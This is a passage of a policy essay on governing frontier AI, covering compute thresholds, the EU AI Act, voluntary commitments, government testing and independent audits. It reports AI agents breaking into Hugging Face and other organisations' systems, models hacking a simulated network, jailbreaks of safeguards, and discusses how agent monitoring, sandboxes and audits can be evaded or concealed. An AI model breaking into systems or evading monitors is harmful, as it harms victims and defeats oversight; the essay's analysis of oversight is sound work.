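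No research showed that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe California's threshold as a rough proxy, which supporters of SB 1047 chose in order to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

The o1 models made the proxy worse because they get better answers by working longer on a question. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The model may solve a problem in the longer attempt that it can't solve in the shorter one, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

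Developers also changed how they train models. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 99 percent of the computing power. By mid-2025, observers thought the later stages of training took 10 to 20 percent. These stages can add a lot of ability with relatively little computing power. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared.

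Training is also getting harder to define. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the operations used to write it. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some of the work happens twice. A model that keeps learning from its users would never reach a final total. Lawmakers can settle each of these questions, but states may settle them differently, and companies near the threshold will prefer the answers that keep them below it.

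The threshold can miss small models that reason well and, as computing gets cheaper, cover large models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would exclude more of those large models but also miss more of the capable small ones. Missing small models does less harm if the law uses the threshold only to identify companies and then regulates their conduct as a whole, since a company that trains both kinds would still be covered because of its large models.

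### Other ways to decide who is covered

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law on the developer. Their example would cover any company that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A company can also be dangerous in ways that no single model reveals. It might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows more about making biological weapons.

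A spending test has gaps too. A company could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion if it found a much cheaper way to train or started from stolen weights. Companies with several subsidiaries could argue about which spending counts. The sample definition also refers to research that aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could dispute whether its work has that aim. California bases its heavier duties on revenue, so a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells nothing would escape them.

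A threshold based on capability would target the dangerous abilities the law is meant to address, but experts disagree about how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. They also think an early law should mainly help find out what the dangers are, and a law that applied only after someone had demonstrated a danger would come too late for that.

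The EU combines the approaches. Under *Article 51* of the Act (European Commission), the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding a set number of operations only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The law-firm note *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff can't evaluate every model and needs a simple way to choose among them.

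### The costs of delay and of early law

Europe's new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people, is probably the clearest case of a rule that came too late. Legislators added it to the 2024 AI Act only after such apps had spread widely, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. Some of this conduct may already have been a crime, as the European Union notes in the amending law, but the AI Act had not banned companies from supplying the tools.

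Postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months will also leave some job applicants with less protection for much longer than that. A system on the market before the new start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is a system intended for public authorities, whose provider has until August 2030 to comply. A company that sells hiring software can therefore launch it in late 2027, before the rules start, and keep selling that version indefinitely without meeting them.

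The EU also introduced duties for general-purpose models a year before it could enforce them. During that gap, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Days later, the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can now also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If it had held these powers earlier, it could have investigated the break-in at once, though it might not have prevented it.

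In California, the harm from the year between SB 1047 and SB 53 was smaller and easier to identify. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a system card until August. SB 53 now requires a transparency report at release.

There is little evidence for opponents' prediction that early AI laws would drive companies away and slow research. European legislators wrote that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected, but they cited consultations with interested parties and gave no estimate of lost investment or abandoned products. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test its critics' predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco after almost a year under SB 53, though a law that mostly requires disclosure gives them little reason to move. In China, DeepSeek was among the first to reproduce OpenAI's approach to reasoning models, more than a year after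 the generative AI measures took effect. The measures didn't stop frontier research there, but they exempted most of it, and nobody knows what Chinese companies would have done without them.

Some developers also now support rules that they could once have called premature. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for third-party evaluators and for permission under competition law to coordinate on safety. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Europe had already legislated for much of this in August 2025. This suggests that the EU chose at least some of the right subjects to regulate early, although it doesn't show whether the rules work.

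### Features that help a law to last

The EU can change the AI Act's compute threshold without passing a new statute, which should help a great deal. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when the state of the art makes it necessary.

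So far the Commission hasn't used this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The official text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25. Delegating the decision saves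 a legislature time, but officials still have to make it, and they may hesitate because companies want stable rules.

Review clauses have a mixed record too. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and legislators added nudification apps to the list within two years. California's annual recommendations start in 2027, and legislators may ignore them. Reopening a law also gives opponents a chance to weaken it. The European amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

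Making a rule very easy to change has a drawback, because a later government can also revoke it easily. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office in January 2025.

Disclosure duties look more durable because they don't depend on how developers build their models. SB 53 and the EU code both require a developer to explain how it manages risk, whatever methods it uses at the time. Rules that require a fixed method can become outdated, as China's draft deadline for retraining would have. However, SB 53 and the EU code were both written after o1 appeared, so neither has yet been tested by a change like that one. A developer can also meet a disclosure duty by accurately describing poor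 safety practices, and the public has little means of checking whether a description is accurate.

A law can also tie its start date to the completion of the standards and guidance it depends on. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a European amendment under which the high-risk duties would begin a set period after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know when the duties start, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies don't know how to meet and postponing them a second time.

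## What governments can do before binding rules exist

European Union legislators postponed the duties that depended on standards for high-risk AI when those standards were late. A government waiting for standards or better evidence can still use its staff, money and existing laws. Britain and the United States have mostly relied on these tools in dealing with frontier developers since 2023. It is much harder to tell whether their actions have made AI safer than to list them.

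### Four channels

A government without an AI law can build expertise, obtain information, secure promises from companies and use the powers it already has.

A government can hire people with the expertise to write and run tests on AI models. If they find a weakness before release, the developer can fix it. This depends on the developer handing over the model and acting on the results. But the staff and tests remain afterwards, so a future regulator would not have to start from nothing.

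Information helps officials decide when to act. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) distinguish what companies must publish from what they report to an agency in confidence. Confidential reports can be more detailed because they don't make trade secrets public. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring companies building the most advanced models to report in confidence on their internal safety tests and the measures protecting their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

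A company that publicly breaks a promise faces no legal penalty, but it may lose customers or prompt legislation. Leicht describes a cruder mechanism in Washington, in which the White House lets companies know what it wants and they comply to avoid the consequences of refusing. Leicht doubts that this is constitutional, but doesn't expect OpenAI or Anthropic to risk their stock market listings by suing.

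Before binding rules exist, governments can use powers they already have, including procurement, export controls and lawsuits. The Defense Department already requires contractors to meet cybersecurity standards, and Winter and Bullock propose attaching similar conditions to federal AI contracts and grants. These conditions would bind only companies that want the money, and officials can use the same leverage for other purposes, as critics say the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Governments can also help AI companies with security. In June 2026, Trump directed national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

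Courts can apply existing laws to new conduct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, plaintiffs brought a class action under a California computer-crime statute, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The threat of such lawsuits may make companies more careful. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a judgment comes long after the harm and is of little use if the harm is permanent.

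### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock turn some of these measures into a strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it proves necessary. Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
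2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will create or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

The second premise is a reason to delay detailed rules, but the fourth is a reason to prepare now. Winter and Bullock leave the argument for the first premise to other writers. They support the third with the example of nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy them, though people can reasonably complain that governments overregulated nuclear power.

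Their programme includes reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security at the companies, and much more hiring. They would let agencies update the definition of a frontier model, and would add audits once reporting works. The strategy is "radical" because they would spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, the remaining 5 percent would justify its cost many times over.

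That argument is too broad, since it would justify almost any expense with a small chance of helping. Also, the main constraint is how few people can do this work, not money. Winter and Bullock themselves report that private salaries can exceed government ones by orders of magnitude and that hiring is slow. A researcher who joins an agency leaves a company's safety team or an outside evaluator.

Much of the programme also needs legislation. An agency can hire and test under its existing authority, but Congress would have to pass the whistleblower bill that Winter and Bullock support. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and they use this figure to argue against a broad ban on state AI laws, such as the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. They argue that such a ban would remove options because Congress would be unlikely to reverse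 it or replace the state laws. But if Congress passes so few laws, it may not pass the parts of their own plan that need legislation either.

A more serious difficulty is that preparation alone will come too late if institutions take years to build and dangerous systems are a year away. Winter and Bullock accept this possibility in their essay, published in April 2026. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for strict limits on development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because only large companies can absorb the cost of such rules. Sacks may be right about the cost, but a government would still need people who could judge whether a model was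 safe enough to release.

### Whether early capacity leads to early use

The obvious objection is that agencies use the tools they have. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and watching them "hallucinate nails". An office set up to test for dangers will find some, and its budget may depend on finding more.

They reply that most of their proposals give the government knowledge, and few give it power over companies. They left out broader emergency powers because they fear abuse, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They admit that they can't rule out misuse of the new authorities.

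The record so far gives the objection limited support. Britain set up its testing institute in 2023 and passed no law on frontier models in the next two years. The European Commission has had the power to change the AI Act's compute threshold and hasn't used it. Of the three, only the American government, which has a much smaller testing body, cut off access to a model, and it used long-standing export controls. Three cases can't establish a rule, but in these, expertise did not lead governments to use force.

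False alarms would also have to be common to outweigh the benefit of being ready. In the earlier worked example, with an even chance that harm comes before the rule, readiness would still be better than plain waiting if it led to a needless rule in half the cases where the danger wasn't real. In that case, though, adopting the rule immediately would be slightly better than either.

The objection is stronger when officials have both knowledge and an existing power that they can use without explaining themselves. An agency that sees a model before release can learn something alarming, and another agency can then act on it. Requiring officials to show their evidence to someone who can check it would be better than keeping testers ignorant. If the testers knew less, the second agency could still act, but on worse information.

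### What British testing has delivered

The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record of any government tester, and its clearest effects are on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some led to engineering fixes. Anthropic reported the same month that British and American government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had restructured them in response.

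This is the best evidence that government testing can change a product without a law behind it. But it comes from companies that benefit from looking responsive, and we can't tell from it how many weaknesses the testers missed.

The institute's review of its first two years of testing found some improvement in safeguards. Its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. They needed only minutes to find one in an earlier model, but several hours in a later model. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers had other reasons to improve their safeguards, including pressure from customers and their own safety teams, so it isn't clear how much the institute contributed.

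The institute's most striking result came on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. But the network was hardened, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

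The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. This gives the public a second opinion on the company's rating. It also shows how quickly the evidence can change. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network had done so only in April, so a legislature that took a year to pass a law would have started before either result.

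OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published its results, and the test didn't decide whether OpenAI could sell the model. The results can help companies and governments strengthen their defences, but no one has yet measured how many have done so.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have models tested by both their own staff and outsiders before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

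*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

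A zero shows only that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had protected its weights. The company may have guarded them well and said nothing, since it has some reason not to describe its defences to thieves. But when the only penalty for breaking a promise is public embarrassment, it is a serious flaw that outsiders can't tell whether the promise was kept.

A high score is not much more informative, since OpenAI led the ranking and its agents broke into Hugging Face a year later. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the break-in. The study also had no comparison group. Some companies were testing their models and publishing the results before they signed, and nobody knows what the others would have done without the commitments.

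### The June 2026 order and the Fable dispute

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier AI model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order is mainly about cybersecurity. It could give national security agencies early access to the models best at hacking, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

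Officials hadn't published the detailed framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments. The British institute depends on such sharing, so a voluntary American scheme might weaken the better-established British one. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The terms of the order don't go that far, but a company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that has other ways to hurt it.

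The government used one of those other ways within three weeks of the order. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, its most capable public model so far, when officials ordered it to cut off access on national security grounds. This was the export control Dean Ball complained about. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, described the dispute in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The government objected to a particular technique for using the model. Anthropic denied that the technique was dangerous, said rival models could do the same, and complained that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence.

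Hadfield takes no side on the facts and argues that the country had "no neutral way to settle it". The example suits Hadfield's argument, since Hadfield helped develop the idea of licensed private verifiers and was writing in support of a bill to create them. Still, the gap Hadfield describes seems real. The government's testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers most export controls, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer.

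An outside examiner could have checked much of what was in dispute. It could have tried the technique on Fable 5 and rival models, then compared how much each helped with a harmful task. If the rivals helped just as much, cutting off Fable 5 alone would have done little for security. If Fable 5 helped much more, the government would have had a good case for singling it out. Examiners with security clearances could have seen the secret evidence and published only a conclusion. People would then have been arguing about the same facts, though they could still have disagreed about how much danger justifies withdrawing a product.

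The best defence of what the government did is that it needed to act quickly. If officials believed that a model already on sale could cause serious damage, waiting weeks for an examination would have been reckless. They could have restricted access briefly while someone checked the evidence, but that requires an examiner ready to start the same day, with tests already written and permission to see both sides' material. Winter and Bullock recommend this kind of preparation, and none was in place in June 2026.

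The dispute is also poor evidence of whether force makes AI safer. The order certainly reduced use of Fable 5, but whether it prevented any harm depends on facts that nobody settled.

### The September 2026 accord

After the Hugging Face break-in and calls from some developers to slow down, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

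Each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough authority. Each also agreed to hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

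Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports his view that the companies would "be policing each other". The companies have some reason to do this, because a disaster at one would damage them all, but they can't see inside each other's laboratories any better than the public can.

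The administration then created a follow-up task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that visa applications submitted by an Anthropic test model prompted the task force's first action. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes plans for a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but its first meeting did not discuss new rules.

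The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
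| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But they are still voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The order is also odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards to be audited against, and each company will write those standards itself. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but an auditor would need a much more precise criterion.

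### How early moves shape later rules

Temporary measures often outlast the governments that adopt them. President Biden's order was revoked, but its stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations is now in the laws of California and New York. Safety frameworks also made their way into law. Developers began publishing them voluntarily, and Winter and Bullock observe that the two states essentially required documents like those the companies already had. This made the laws easier to pass and to obey, but legislators therefore started from the companies' idea of what a safety policy should contain.

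If Congress requires audits in 2027, auditors will probably begin with whatever tests the British institute, the American center and a few nonprofits have already written. Those tests cover cyberattacks and biological weapons better than how a company makes decisions. Congress may also copy the accord's arrangement, in which each developer hires its own auditor, simply because it is already running. States are considering other arrangements in their audit bills.

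Early moves also determine which institution gets the work by default. In Washington several departments want control of AI policy, and Leicht warns that expertise built in one of them may go to waste if another wins. The director of national intelligence chairs the new task force, and a defence undersecretary is to build its incident reporting system. If companies get used to reporting through that system, a later law may well leave the job with national security officials. They are good at protecting secrets, but the public would probably learn less from them than from a civilian agency.

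There is fairly good evidence that early action shapes later law, but little evidence that it prevents harm. Government testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the developers themselves. Developers' promises have led them to publish more documents, but researchers have mostly been able to grade only those documents. Governments can force a model off the market within hours, but the one clear case depended on a claim that nobody outside the dispute could check. Better evidence would come from a public record of what each government test found, what the developer changed and whether the change worked. The American center could help supply this record if it resumed publishing its research.

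## The argument for outside examiners and what they must be able to see

When the American government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, nobody outside the dispute could check whether the officials or the company had the facts right. The same problem arises, less dramatically, with most claims about the safety of a frontier model, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The argument for independent examiners starts from there:

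1. Developers have reasons to judge themselves kindly.
2. Publishing more information can't solve this, because some of the relevant facts are confidential or dangerous.
3. Legislatures and government agencies lack the speed and expertise to do all the checking themselves.
4. An outside examiner can have expertise, access and independence at the same time.
5. Therefore, such examiners should check the leading developers and report to the public and the state.

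### The premises and the objections to them

A developer decides whether a model is safe to release while its rivals are preparing to release theirs. It also chooses the vendors that assess its models, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out. Any bias that results may be unintentional. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

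Developers can answer that they have more to lose from a disaster than any auditor does, and that they sometimes publish bad news about themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic had at first missed these incidents, so honesty alone wasn't enough. Boeing also had strong reasons to avoid crashes, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a case where commercial pressure overrode safety and regulators left too much of the checking to the company.

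Outside checks can help even an honest developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) notes that outsiders test safety conclusions with different methods, which shows whether those conclusions still hold. Outsiders can also bring expertise the company lacks. And a careful developer may want an audit to prove that it is careful, because a careless rival can make the same claims without taking the same care.

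Publication would help, but it can't replace outside examiners. If developers posted their test results and incident logs, thousands of researchers could read them, and the public would rely less on a small group of examiners with secret access. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should publish more. But a full description of how a company confines its AI agents would help someone trying to break in, and in biosecurity even a test's questions and answers can be too dangerous to publish. A test also loses much of its value once developers can train models on its questions. Published statements can also be false, which is why investors who can read a company's accounts still want an auditor to check them against records that investors can't see.

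The premise about governments is weaker. Britain's institute has shown that a government that spends the money can test models well enough to find real weaknesses. AI companies can outbid private examiners for scarce experts, just as they can outbid governments. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments would struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. They also don't want a single institution to control oversight of AI. The Fable dispute supports this concern, because the government was a party to it. But Brundage and colleagues want governments to set standards for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent ones. Their argument supports having private examiners work alongside government testers rather than replace them.

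The most doubtful premise is that one examiner can combine expertise, access and independence. People with the right expertise have often worked for AI companies and may still own shares in them. The developer grants access, and Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may go easy on the developer.

Other industries do manage the combination, though not always well. Charnock and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant, and that bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. But both are government officials with a legal right to be there, which private AI examiners generally lack. Financial auditors are a closer comparison because they are private firms that routinely see confidential records, but they failed badly at Enron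 and Wirecard. Several examiners can also share the work. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to bring in several organisations with different specialities and let them publish their disagreements.

Even if all four premises are true, an examiner's report may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classed 179 of them as significant risks. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems quietly, so the figure doesn't prove neglect. But the argument still needs a fifth premise, that someone will act on what examiners find.

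### What an audit should cover

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed plan for what examiners should do. The 48 listed authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of the examining. They also include Dean Ball, who made the case for waiting, though the authors don't all endorse every claim.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
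- AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended
- theft or sabotage of models and data
- harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

They say the California and New York laws leave out emotional dependence and similar harms altogether. Their own plan does not cover slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The auditor should examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, the computers that train and run its models, and how managers make decisions about safety. Even an accurate audit of one released model can miss other risks at the company. The company may have an internal tool with much broader permissions than its public product, or it may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause harm when it works as an agent over many steps. The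 company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed.

An auditor who tries to examine every part of a company may not examine any of them thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may have to concentrate on one area, but they want the report to state what the auditor left out and why, so that nobody mistakes a good result in that area for a good result for the whole company.

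### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels depend partly on how much access the auditor has to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, and grey-box access lets the auditor examine some of these.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can reveal | What it can miss | Rough cost |
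|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some without safety filters; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use; internal safety arguments; staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; broken procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
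| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; inspections without notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

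At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. It might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It might report that it had rerun the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. AAL-3 would satisfy most people, but not someone who thinks the company would cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for that sort of distrust, which might exist between the United States and China if they agreed on common safety standards.

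They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest, as one possible definition, that a leading developer is a company that in the past year has produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were much less sure of these dates. METR's three-week pilot inside Anthropic in March had some of the access of AAL-2 but was shorter and narrower.

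This recommendation is in some tension with the argument for having auditors, which begins with distrust of developers' motives. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 rely on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. The best defence is that an AAL-2 audit can catch a good deal of wishful thinking and carelessness, which are probably more common than fraud. It is much less useful to anyone who suspects deliberate concealment.

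### One claim under rising access

A developer might claim that "our safeguards hold during internal deployment". Charnock and colleagues divide such safeguards into parts that an examiner can check separately. Monitoring software has to cover what the company's AI agents do, flag harmful actions and pass the flags to someone who reviews them in time. If monitoring fails, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and limits on the agents' permissions should still contain them.

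Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose the monitors cover 90 percent of attempted harmful actions and flag 80 percent of those they cover, and reviewers stop 70 percent of the flagged actions in time. Monitoring then stops

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504,

or about half of the attempts. If the sandbox and permission limits block nine in ten of the rest, about 5 percent still succeed. The company could truthfully advertise an 80 percent detection rate without having shown that its safeguards hold.

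An examiner with only public model access can't measure any of these numbers. The examiner can put the released model in a home-made sandbox and see whether it tries to escape. If it does, the company's internal models may well need strong safeguards. If it doesn't, the examiner learns little about the risk inside the company, where a newer model with fewer restrictions may have access to valuable code and training systems. Early access to the unreleased model would let the examiner test the right model, but still not in the setting where the company uses it. Stephen Casper and others argued in a 2024 paper that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cited the paper in comments on California's draft report on frontier AI.

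An examiner with access to logs and documents can check the company's figures. The most useful records include the rules for which activity the software monitors, past flags, transcripts of what agents did, and the company's tests of its monitors. The examiner might find that the 80 percent detection rate was measured on easy attacks, or that reviewers left urgent flags unopened for days.

Reading a sample of transcripts can't rule out rare harmful actions. If an examiner reads 300 randomly chosen sessions and finds no harmful action, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of sessions contain one, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. If the company's agents run a million sessions a month, almost 10,000 of them could still be harmful. The calculation also assumes that the sample was random and the logs were complete. At this stage, the examiner can reject the claim if the company's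 records clearly contradict it, but records that support the claim are reliable evidence only if they are complete and accurate.

Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as which alerts engineers ignore and who gets exceptions to the rules. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But employees may hold back because they fear legal trouble or their managers' reaction, so the examiner still has to check what they say against the records.

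An examiner with access to internal systems can measure the safeguards directly. They can stage a fake attack in ordinary traffic, then see whether the monitors flag it and how long a reviewer takes to respond. They can also tell a capable model to try to escape from the sandbox the company actually uses, and check whether agents hold passwords or computing power that their tasks don't require. In its pilot at Anthropic, METR found monitoring faults, including one it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

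The examiner might then conclude that over six weeks, with the models and settings in use at the time, the safeguards stopped 57 of 60 staged attacks. This is much better evidence for the claim, but it covers only the attacks the examiner tried. It also goes out of date when the company changes its monitors or gives agents new permissions. A dishonest company could hide a second set of systems, which is why the higher assurance levels add continuous monitoring and a full account of the company's computing power.

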